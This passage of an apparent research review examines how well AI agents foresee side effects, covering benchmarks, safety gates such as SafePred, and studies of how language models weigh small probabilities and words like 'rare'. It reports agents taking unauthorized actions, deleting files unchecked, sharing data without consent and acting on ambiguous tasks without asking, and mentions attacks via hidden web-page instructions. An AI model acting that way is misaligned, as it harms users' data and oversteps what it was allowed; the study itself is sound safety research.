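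The paper also reports that 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal included such a change. Ambiguous tasks raise this figure because the benchmark automatically counts their goal as met. In these 45 tasks, the agent should ask what the user means, for example when two emails fit the description, but models acted without asking in 38.8% of the runs. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change.

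Agents made unauthorized changes about twice as often when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool. This is only an association, but it is what one would expect if agents fail to trace an action's effects through connected records.

Neither benchmark measures forecasts. An agent that empties a file may not have foreseen the loss, or may have foreseen it and considered it acceptable. To tell these apart, a researcher has to ask the model about the action.

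### Knowing a danger and noticing it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, did this with 328 risky runs from ToolEmu. They turned each run into three tests:

- **Knowledge:** the model reads a short, abstract description of the situation and the action, and says whether the action is risky.
- **Identification:** the model reads the full record of the run, with the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' output, and says whether it is risky.
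- **Execution:** the model takes over as the agent just before the risky action and decides what to do next. It passes only if a language-model evaluator gives its action the top safety score.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.4% | 82.0% | 8.5% |
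| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

The models nearly always recognized a danger in the abstract, but missed about a fifth of the same dangers in the full record. The abstract version is easier because the description includes the mistake. In one description, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help and the agent deletes files without verifying their importance. In the full record, the model has to notice, among many commands and outputs, that the agent never made that check. A consequence simulator faces the second kind of problem, so a model's good answers to general questions about dangerous commands are weak evidence that it will foresee a particular harm.

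All 328 runs were risky, however, so a model that answered "yes" every time would score 100% on the first two tests. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect how readily they call things dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, beat GPT-4 on identification by almost 25 percentage points, but it probably didn't understand the runs that much better. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

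The gap between identifying dangers and acting safely is even wider. DeepSeek-R1 recognized 88.4% of the dangers when asked, but acted safely in only 15.6% of the same situations. The execution prompt included an instruction to complete the task but no question about risks, so the result suggests that models often don't apply what they know unless prompted. This supports using a separate simulator to check each action.

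Tang and colleagues built a system in which a second copy of the model, the verifier, criticizes a proposed action before the agent carries it out. Another step first rewrites the concrete run as an abstract description, to make the task more like the one that models do well. In one example, the agent was about to share financial data. Without the abstract description, the verifier flagged the date range of the records, but with it, the verifier flagged that the agent was sending sensitive information without the user's consent.

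With the verifier and the rewriting step, the average share of safe actions across eight models rose from 14% to 69%. Safety instructions in the agent's own prompt raised it to 45% without either, which is more than half of the improvement. The researchers fully compared the verifier with and without rewriting only on GPT-4o-mini, where rewriting helped somewhat. The agents' helpfulness ratings were about the same as with safety instructions alone, so the verifier did not simply block everything. Rewriting can also hide a decisive detail from the verifier if the summary leaves it out.

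### High accuracy and missed risks

Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts on safe steps as well as risky ones, so their test can detect false alarms. They gave seven models recorded runs from two environments. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with rules about permissions and information flow, and IS-Bench has simulated household tasks. Each model received the history so far, the proposed action and some safety rules, and predicted whether a particular step would be risky and which rules it would break. A horizon of one means the proposed action itself, two means the step after it, and so on, up to six in HarnessAudit and three in IS-Bench.

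Accuracy is the share of all steps that the predictor classifies correctly, risk recall is the share of risky steps that it flags, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. The table assumes that 50 of 1,000 steps are risky. Its last column counts each missed loss as 1,503 and each unnecessary precaution as 7, as in the database example.

| Predictor | Risky steps flagged | False alarms | Accuracy | Risk recall | Precision | Total cost |
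|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% | none | 75,150 |
| Warns often | 40 of 50 | 100 | 89% | 80% | 29% | 15,730 |

The predictor that never warns is more accurate but leads to nearly five times the losses. It is the yes-or-no equivalent of the simulator that assigns a 0.1% risk to everything and gets a good Brier score.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in real predictors. Models were often fairly accurate but had low recall for risks, especially in the household tasks when they had only general safety guidance or rules extracted from other tasks. Giving a model the full rules for the task could raise recall even when it didn't give the highest accuracy. The paper plots each model's recall without printing the values, so readers can mostly tell which models had higher recall but not by how much. On HarnessAudit, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every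 later horizon than for the proposed action itself. Six steps ahead and with the full rules, it was more accurate when it worked through the intermediate steps one by one, but it caught more of the risks when it judged the sixth step directly. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, had comparatively stable recall when it judged the later steps directly.

The decline at longer horizons partly reflects how the test defines a correct answer. In an example from the paper, an agent inspects a report, drafts a summary, publishes it with personal identifiers and then acknowledges that the job is done. Only the third step counts as risky. A predictor that expects the leak at the second step is marked wrong at both steps, with a false alarm at the second and a miss at the third, although it foresaw the leak. It must also guess the agent's next actions, because the labels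 come from the recorded run. Low recall several steps ahead therefore reflects errors about timing and the agent's choices as well as failures to foresee harm. Someone deciding whether to allow an action would care more about whether it leads to harm at any of the next six steps than about the exact step.

A predictor can consider a harm and still dismiss it. In one run, an agent was about to file a compliance report. The predictor explicitly ruled out several kinds of violation, including overreach, and gave a risk score of zero. The agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule.

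In another case, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The system blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the strip could not be switched off. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor's output still mentioned the live strip but scored the risk at 0.45. The system blocked only actions that scored above 0.7, so it let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check. The score may combine likelihood with severity, so it isn't necessarily a 45% chance of harm. If it were, a threshold of 0.7 would be far too high for a serious injury, given that the firm with the database should change course at a probability of 0.46%.

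### Safer because less gets done

Zhao and colleagues showed that a forecast can improve safety even when it is wrong. They reversed the predictions that controlled their gate, so it blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. The table gives the results on HarnessAudit, where both scores run from 0 to 100 and higher is better.

| What the gate used | Qwen3.5-27B: safety / completion | GLM-5.3-Flash: safety / completion | Gemini-3.7-Flash: safety / completion |
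|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result of trying the action on a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversing the predictions gave all three models their best safety score but left most of the work undone. Most actions are harmless, so a gate that blocks the actions predicted to be safe blocks nearly all of them, and the agent breaks few rules because it does almost nothing. A good safety score is therefore not evidence of foresight unless the completion score is also good.

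By that standard, the normal predictions had some value in the digital workflows. Qwen's safety score rose by more than eight points while its completion score fell by about one. The gate also raised the safety score of a fourth model, GPT-5.6-Terra, by nearly six points, but lowered its completion score by almost five. The experiment did not include a gate that blocks the same number of actions at random, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from foresight. In the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. The gate used about six times as many tokens per task as running without predictions in the digital workflows, and three times as many in the household tasks.

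Replacing the predictor's explanation with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score further, to 88.6, although completion fell to 71.9. The gate still received the predictor's original verdict that the action was risky or safe, so the result suggests that the explanation added little to safety but does not show how much the verdict contributed. Zhao and colleagues take it as evidence for the broader claim that agents do not use the content of predictions faithfully.

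The last row of the table replaces the forecast with the action's observed result, which should have helped a great deal if bad forecasts were the main problem. Gemini's safety score rose by ten points compared with normal predictions, but the other two models' scores fell slightly. Better forecasts of single actions would apparently not have been enough for those two.

### A guardrail with large gains

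*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results, and Zhao and colleagues drew on its design for their gate. The system predicts an action's immediate result and its longer-term effect on the task, then checks both against a list of safety rules. If the predicted risk is too high, it sends the agent an explanation of the problem and has the agent revise its plan. The paper's motivating example is an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get one project running. The project works, but other software that depends on the old version breaks.

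The researchers tested SafePred on OS-Harm and WASP, with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the predictor. OS-Harm contains both ordinary computer tasks and attacks, and WASP consists of attacks in which someone hides instructions on a web page. They compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which judges actions from the current state without predicting later effects.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
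|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

Unlike the reversed gate, SafePred improved both safety and task completion, so its safety gains can't come from blocking everything. But most of those gains have little to do with foreseeing delayed side effects. The largest came on WASP, where the danger is an attack already on the page, and the researchers class all of these tasks as short-term risks.

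The long-term risks are in OS-Harm, where the agent followed the rules in 93.2% of tasks even without a guardrail. The percentages imply 44 such tasks, so SafePred's improvement to 100% is a difference of three tasks. A generic safety prompt also reached 100%, but the agent then completed only one task. The paper reports that the agent completed 35% of these tasks with SafePred, which matches the overall figure but is impossible with 44 tasks. Subtracting the short-term results from the total gives 11 of 44, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a guardrail. When the researchers removed the long-term prediction, rule-following fell back to about 93%. This is consistent with useful foresight, but three tasks are too few to establish it.

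The researchers also had SafePred label individual steps in WASP as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6% of the time, slightly ahead of HarmonyGuard at 89.5%, and called 4.5% of the safe steps unsafe. The paper does not report risk recall. With r for the share of steps that are risky and f for the false alarm rate on safe steps, the missing number follows from

accuracy = (1 − r)(1 − f) + r × recall

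SafePred caught about 47% of the risky steps if 10% of all steps were risky, and about 79% if 30% were. The same accuracy is therefore consistent with missing about half of the risky steps or only about a fifth of them.

### Indirect effects in worlds with known causes

Some side effects appear only after a change has passed through several parts of a system. *Outcome-Aware Agents* gives the example of a database migration that works as requested but drops a constraint that other services depend on, so nothing fails until those services run. The paper asks whether a simulator predicts such effects better if its structure represents what causes what.

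It answers this in artificial worlds with 10 or 20 variables. Each variable's next value depends on the current values of its causes, plus random noise, and an action sets one or two variables to chosen values. The danger lies in a variable further down the chain, so a simulator has to follow the effect through the system. In each of 300 test situations per world, the paper's planner screens six candidate actions by simulating three steps ahead, and takes none if all six look unsafe. The measure is

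(violations − violations with perfect knowledge) / (violations when assuming no effect − violations with perfect knowledge)

The score is 0 for a planner that knows the true equations and 1 for one that assumes its actions change nothing. If those two planners choose unsafe actions 10% and 35% of the time, a planner that scores 0.25 chooses them about 16% of the time.

For each variable, the structured simulator learns a separate mechanism and which other variables affect it. The figures below compare it with the best unstructured simulator. The unstructured simulators include versions whose treatment of actions the researcher corrected with the wrapper described earlier.

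| Test | Structured, on observed variables | Best unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, action sets one | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, action sets two | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, action sets one | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the first row is within the noise. The advantage is clearer in the second row, where none of the simulators was trained on actions on two variables. A simulator that models each mechanism separately can combine them for a new action. But when the structured simulator learned its own internal variables instead of using the observed ones, it did worse than all the others, with 0.68 for 10 variables and 0.90 for 20. In that case, an action on the first internal variable no longer corresponded to an action on the first real one.

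The structured simulator scored 0.24 with 10 variables even when it was given the true causal graph. Errors about the strength of each effect therefore still lead to unsafe choices, even when the causal links are correct.

The current version of this study withdraws an earlier claim of a 36-fold reduction in safety violations. The simulator used in the earlier version had learned a graph with no connections. The test did not reveal this because each action directly set either the dangerous variable or the goal, so the simulator did not have to predict any indirect effects. A benchmark for side effects can fail in the same way if the harm is visible in the action itself.

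The study did not test language models, and its artificial worlds give the structured simulator an advantage because both use the same kind of equations. The study does suggest that consequence simulators for software could improve by explicitly tracking an action's targets, which often have names, such as database fields and configuration settings, instead of predicting the next state as free text. It is unknown whether this would help a language model.

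### Severity and probability together

Most of these tests check only whether a harm occurs. *Task Success Is Not Enough* states that its checks do not assess how serious an unauthorized change is. Yet the firm's decision depends on both the likelihood and the severity of data loss, and the type of harm is a poor guide to its severity. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) points out that a privacy harm can be a draft that someone can still delete or a disclosure that nobody can take back, and it proposes a severity scale for actions that agents have carried out. *AURA-Eval* (2026) varies how bad the harm in a scenario is separately from how hard the harm is to detect, so it can show whether agents take more care when the potential harm is worse.

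Severity ratings often come from language models. In *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark of hazards for robots and other embodied agents, two models rated each hazard from 1 to 10, and their rankings agreed closely (a correlation of 0.94). People agreed with the resulting order in 93.3% of 30 comparisons. Every comparison was between hazards from different severity levels, so the results don't show whether the ratings distinguish hazards within a level. A ranking also doesn't measure how many times worse one harm is than another, which an expected-value calculation requires.

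*Safe for Whom?* (2025) comes closest to grading both the likelihood and the severity of harm. It scores chatbot advice to a particular user on a separate seven-point scale for each. This distinguishes advice that will probably cause a minor problem from advice that might, rarely, cause a disaster. However, the scores are judgments about the advice, and nobody tracked what happened to the users. Tang and colleagues also consider likelihood and severity, but combine them in a single score from 0 to 3, which loses the distinction.

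Other work checks probabilities but leaves out severity. *NEXUS* (2026) estimates the chance that an agent's plan is unsafe, using a simple statistical model rather than a language model's forecast. The model has nine features, such as the plan's length and whether it contains irreversible steps. Platt scaling reduced its expected calibration error by a factor of about 6.5, but the test set has only about 64 synthetic cases, too few to confirm a stated risk of 1%. *Scalable Delphi* reports well-calibrated estimates from language models, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. However, those models estimated how often agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks, and they could see other agents' success rates and the rates on other tasks.

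None of these tests compares a model's stated probability and severity for the same side effect with what then happened, and such a test may not exist yet. It would also need a realistic mix of situations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes safety benchmarks for ranking models mostly by simple frequencies, such as the share of requests they refuse, and proposes weighting the results by how common each kind of situation is in real use. A simulator that gave every action a 50% chance of damage would look fairly well calibrated on a benchmark like VeriHarm-Bench, where more than half of the runs end in harm, but it would be useless in ordinary work, where harm is rarer.

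## Do models weigh small probabilities the way people do?

An accurate forecast can still lead to a bad decision if the decision-maker gives it the wrong weight. Someone may believe that an operation carries a 1% risk of death and still choose as if the risk were 4%. The 4% is a decision weight, the probability that would explain the person's choices if they weighted each outcome by its probability. The forecasting tests in earlier sections measured the probabilities models gave. Most experiments on whether models treat small probabilities as people do measure decision weights instead, and a model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

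### From probability to weight

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave the best-known formula for decision weights as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk. It turns a stated probability p into a weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little, and if it is above 1, the reverse happens. For losses, Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.69. A stated 1% then gets a weight of

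0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.0417 / 1.0508 = 0.040

or about 4%. The same formula gives these values at other points:

| Stated probability of a loss | Weight in the choice |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

Peters, Adamou and colleagues (2020) point out in *What are we weighting for?* that Tversky and Kahneman had no mechanism in mind for their probability weighting formula and chose it because it fits the data.

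In the database example, the shortcut is worth taking only if the chance of data loss is below about 0.46%. Suppose the simulator states 0.1% when the true chance is 1%, and the person in charge treats the weight for 0.1%, which is 0.84%, as if it were the probability. That person correctly makes the backup, because the overweighting offsets the simulator's underestimate. But the same person also turns down shortcuts with a true risk between 0.04% and 0.46%, which are worth taking. If the simulator omits data loss altogether, the person has no probability to overweight and takes the shortcut.

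### Risks people are told and risks they learn

People typically overweight small probabilities when they are told the odds. When they have to learn the odds from the results of repeated choices, they tend to act as if rare events were less likely than they are. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, trace this finding to Barron and Erev (2003) and to Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004). The difference between the two situations is called the description-experience gap.

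Luck in sampling can produce part of the gap, because a short record usually contains no instance of a rare event. Peters and colleagues point out that a short record can also make a rare event look too common. If an event with a probability of 0.1% happens once in 100 observations, it looks ten times as common as it is. Memory seems to matter too. Horowitz and Plonsky describe a wave-like pattern in which people's sensitivity to a rare event drops just after it happens, reaches its lowest point about three choices later, and peaks about 12 to 15 choices after the event.

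A consequence simulator may face both situations. When it writes a forecast, it draws on training text in which most migrations presumably go well, which is a little like learning from experience. When a prompt mentions a 1% chance of data loss, that is like being told the odds. So a model could leave data loss out of its own forecast and still give it too much weight once a prompt states its probability. This is only an analogy, but it shows why a test with lotteries can't establish how a model forecasts. The lottery supplies the harm and its probability, while a simulator has to identify both itself.

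Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that a model can have rational beliefs and still make irrational choices. They asked twelve older models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. Ten questions tested beliefs, such as whether the model accounts for base rates, and six tested preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions but mostly human-like, irrational answers to five of the six preference questions. Larger and newer models were generally more rational in their beliefs and more human-like in their preferences. But the belief questions were short puzzles with known answers, and a model can solve those without being able to forecast a software failure.

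### Lotteries with stated odds

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, were among the first to fit the weighting formula to language models. They gave a model a gamble and seven sure amounts and asked whether it would accept each sure amount instead. The amount at which the model switches is the gamble's certainty equivalent. Someone who takes probabilities and money at face value would trade a 10% chance of $50 for $5, and consistent departures from such values reveal the weights. They used 56 settings and asked about each one 100 times.

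Of nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed a basic consistency check, which required a single switching point in more than 80% of answers. Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo all failed. Neither model that passed distorted the probabilities of gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted small probabilities even more than people do. It was also less reliable with losses and sometimes chose against the strategy it had just stated, so confusion may explain part of the overweighting. Both models are now several generations old.

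One of Bini and colleagues' preference questions involves a gain and a loss, each with a probability of 0.1%. People who overweight such small probabilities tend to gamble on the gain and pay to avoid the risk of the loss, as they do when they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. This was the only one of the 16 questions on which all four of the study's large benchmark models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) gave some answers that were neither rational nor human-like. A model that shows human-like preferences on other questions may therefore not treat very small probabilities as people do.

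Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested whether prospect theory describes models at all. They took 35 pairs of lotteries from an earlier study of people, had seven models choose 256 times in each pair, and fitted one γ to each model. They counted a fit as reliable if the predicted choice rates were off by no more than 0.20 on average and the theory beat random guessing by at least a set margin. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the weighting formula to each γ.

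| Chooser | γ | Reliable fit? | Implied weight of a stated 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier study) | 0.685 | | 4.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.577 | yes | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.753 | no | 3.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.814 | yes | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.867 | yes | 1.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.896 | no | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 2.888 | yes | 0.0002% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.645 | yes | 0.000005% |

The formula probably describes Qwen2.5-7B's choices poorly. It implies that the model treats a 1% risk as a risk of about one in 19 million, but it has a single parameter, so its value at 1% depends on how the model chose at every other probability. The fit for Qwen2.5-7B also implies that losses count for a hundredth as much as gains, which is implausible. The bar for reliability was low, since no model improved on random guessing by more than 0.225 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

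The researchers also switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate expected values, because the original experiments were meant to elicit quick, intuitive answers from people. The table is therefore weak evidence about how a simulator would behave when free to calculate.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers with phrases such as "highly unlikely". They first found the numerical probability that each model treated as equally attractive to each phrase, so the new lotteries should have been roughly equivalent to the old ones for that model. The models' general attitude to risk stayed fairly stable, but loss aversion and γ shifted considerably. γ rose for most models, which means they gave less weight to small probabilities. Qwen2.5-32B's parameters also shifted, though less than Mistral-7B's. Some of this shift may come from the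 method, because the researchers rescaled the probabilities for each pair of phrases to add up to 100%. If a model treated two phrases as 32% and 90%, the analysis would use 26% and 74%. Even so, a γ measured with numbers does not reliably predict how a model will treat a risk described in words.

More recent models seem to take stated odds largely at face value. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) tested nine models on choices between gambles and sure amounts. Five of them, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble in 94.3 to 99.9% of cases where it had the higher expected value, and in only 0.2 to 10% of cases where it had the lower one. Prospect theory still fitted best for eight of the nine models, because it captured the remaining departures from expected value, such as a preference for the sure amount when the expected values were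 equal. The models showed little loss aversion, weighting losses between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as gains. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for people is about 2.25 times, which *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses as its benchmark in a similar test.

If such a model has to decide about the database and reads a forecast of 0.1%, it will probably treat the risk as 0.1% and take the shortcut. Because it calculates correctly, it lacks the accidental protection that the person got from overweighting the same forecast.

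### Odds that models read from a history

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and 360 people on choices between lotteries. One version of the prompt gave the probabilities, and the other listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The models split into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 chose much like an agent that maximizes expected payoff, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. It was only 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked lotteries on which people depart from expected value.

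The histories moved every leading model away from maximizing expected payoff. The shift was modest for most of the leading reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. The fitted values of γ tell a less tidy story:

| Chooser | γ with stated odds | γ with a history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
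| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

When the odds are stated, GPT-5.1 and the human participants have almost the same γ, although GPT-5.1 nearly always chose the better gamble and people did not. In the fit, this difference shows up in other parameters, mainly the one for how consistently each chooser picks the option it prefers. With only three basic pairs of lotteries, many combinations of parameters can explain the same choices. Fitting a slightly different version of the theory changed the human γ from 0.79 to 0.13. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates, and the table can't establish that GPT-5.1 overweights small probabilities.

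The history column also lacks the underweighting that people show when they learn from experience, which would require a γ clearly above 1. This may be because the models saw the whole record at once, including any rare payoffs in it, and didn't have to learn over time. A short record can differ by chance from the true odds, which could explain some of the shift away from maximizing expected payoff, and many models did choose better with 100 payoffs than with 20. But chance can't explain why the shift was much larger in conversational models, which saw the same kind of record.

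Horowitz and Plonsky have agents choose repeatedly, which is closer to the original experiments. They report that the agents show human-like biases but learn differently from people, so similar choices may not have the same cause.

### Imitation, recall or training

One possible reason for human-like weights is that models learn from text written by people. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues, 2024) treats language models as implicit models of human behaviour for this reason. Told to impersonate "a human called Jerry" in a bargaining game, GPT-4 turned down very low offers, as people often do, although any offer was better than nothing. This shows that GPT-4 could imitate a human bias on request, but not that a model has the bias when asked for its own choice. The spread of γ from 0.577 to 3.645 is also hard to explain by simple imitation.

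Models may also recognize the lotteries, since textbooks have reprinted the classic ones for decades. Ross and colleagues changed the wording of the original prompts but say they can't rule out recall. Ge and colleagues used new lotteries that only resemble the classic ones, so recall is less likely to have affected their results. Recall could make models' choices either more or less like people's, because the same textbooks also explain how to calculate an expected value.

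Training after the initial learning from text probably matters more. Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, but they don't test this. Ge and colleagues have better evidence for a different effect because they compared related open models. For example, the mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B was much closer to maximizing expected payoff than the conversational version. They saw no systematic effect from the later stages of training, including the one that uses preference data, and suggest that the difference arises earlier, when a model learns from worked examples. This would also explain why the older models that Bini and colleagues tested became more human-like with each generation while recent ones mostly follow expected value. But the comparison covers only a few model families, and no one has varied the training stages specifically to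 test how they affect the weighing of small probabilities.

### When extra weight is sensible

Peters and colleagues argue that overweighting small probabilities can be a reasonable response to uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, rather than an error. An experimenter who designs a lottery knows the odds exactly, but people outside the laboratory have to estimate them from limited records. The relative error of these estimates is largest for rare events. A cautious person might therefore add one standard error to every estimate and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If three of 300 migrations lost data, this raises the 1% estimate to about 1.5%. Across a range of outcomes, the rule produces the same kind of curve as Tversky and Kahneman's formula.

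Uncertainty alone does not justify the extra weight if the goal is to maximize expected value. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is 1%, and the firm should use 1%. The argument works when the stated figure is more likely to be far too low than far too high. Suppose a simulator says 0.1% and is usually right, but in one case in twenty it has missed something and the true risk is 10%. The firm should then use

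0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.6%

which is six times the stated figure and enough to justify the backup. In a lottery, where the odds are fixed by definition, the same sixfold increase would be a mistake. So a model that takes stated odds at face value may look perfectly rational in the laboratory and still be too trusting of another model's forecast.

The rule of adding a standard error corrects estimates for harms that have already happened a few times, but not for harms missing from the record. If none of the 300 migrations lost data, the estimate and its calculated standard error are both zero, so the rule adds nothing.

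Peters and colleagues also mention a 28 February 2020 article in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed Americans' worries about the coronavirus to their neglect of its low probability. A major outbreak followed within about a month. One case chosen with hindsight can't show that giving small probabilities extra weight is generally wise, but it does show that someone who calls a weight excessive may have the probability wrong.

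*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) proposes a different explanation for the distortion, in which the mind encodes probabilities imprecisely, though more precisely near 0 and 1 than in the middle, and then makes its best inference from the imprecise value. This account fitted the prices that 75 people put on gambles better than the alternatives did. It is an open question whether anything similar happens inside a language model.

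### Long shots in prediction markets

If people overweight small probabilities, they may pay too much for bets on unlikely outcomes. Gamblers and economists have long known this pattern as the favourite-longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less on average than bets on likely ones. This matters because evaluators often judge models' forecasts against market prices.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million trades on Polymarket between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what purchases below 10 cents, on contracts that pay one dollar, would have earned if the buyers had held them to the end. The result depends on how one averages:

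| Equal weight for | Return on purchases below 10 cents | 95% interval | Observed frequency minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.24 points |
| Each dollar spent | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | −0.23 points |
| Each event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.20 points |

Long shots had lower returns in events with many questions, such as one for each candidate in an election, and in the events that attracted the most money. In the first row, buyers lost money even though the outcomes happened slightly more often than the prices implied. This happened because the return divides each error by the price, so overpricing among the cheapest contracts outweighs underpricing among the others.

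The second row implies an average price of about 1.2 cents for outcomes that happened about 0.96% of the time. That difference is tiny on the scale of the Brier score, and the interval for the return includes zero. The bias is much clearer in politics, where long shots lost 46% of the money spent on them, so prices were nearly twice as high as the outcomes justified. Cryptocurrency questions showed a smaller bias in the same direction, and sports showed none.

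Suppose a political market prices an outcome at 2% and a model forecasts 1%. An evaluator who treats the price as the true probability will conclude that the model underweights unlikely events. But if this outcome is as overpriced as political long shots generally are, its true probability is about 1.1%, and the model's forecast is closer. A model that copies the market will have the same bias as the market. Evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring both the market and the model against what actually happens, although doing so at such low probabilities requires a great many questions.

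A price also reflects both what buyers believe the odds are and how much weight they give them. A buyer who pays 2 cents for a 1% chance of winning $1 may have misjudged the odds, or may know them and enjoy the gamble. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on long shots among both experienced and inexperienced accounts, and also in markets without reported fees. These findings rule out some simple explanations, but their data can't distinguish between the two kinds of buyer.

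## What do "unlikely" and "rare" mean in a model's risk judgment?

Many consequence simulators describe risks in words, for example that data loss is "possible but unlikely". A person or another program then has to turn those words into a probability before anyone can calculate an expected value or a training score.

Words often replace numbers even when the numbers exist. *PlainPairs* (2026) compares the prescriber and patient texts of American medicine labels. At least one percentage appears in 91.5% of the side-effect sections for prescribers but in only 3.3% of the medication guides for patients, so patients usually learn that a side effect can occur but not how often.

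### Two readings of "rare"

European guidance on medicine labelling uses "rare" for side effects that affect between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025, *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*). People generally take the word to mean a much higher probability. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines earlier studies into a table of the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, in which "rare" averages 7% and "very unlikely" 11.6%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews 24 studies in which people put numbers on such words, and its pooled figure for "rare" is 10%. Four chatbots that Jackson and colleagues tested in March 2025 put "rare" at 4.2% on average.

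Suppose a simulator labels data loss from the shortcut "rare". The backup is worth +3, and the shortcut is better only if the chance of data loss is below about 0.46%.

| Reading of "rare" | Chance of data loss | Expected damage | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidance, lower limit | 0.01% | 0.15 | +9.85 | shortcut |
| European guidance, upper limit | 0.1% | 1.5 | +8.49 | shortcut |
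| Four chatbots, average | 4.2% | 63 | −53.4 | backup |
| People, Duan and colleagues | 7% | 105 | −95.7 | backup |
| People, Andreadis and colleagues | 10% | 150 | −141 | backup |

The expected damage is 70 to 700 times higher at 7% than under the European definition. The firm loses far more by underestimating the risk than by overestimating it. If the simulator's estimate is 0.05% and the firm reads it as 7%, the firm makes an unnecessary backup and loses about 6 units. In the reverse case, it takes the shortcut and loses about 99 units.

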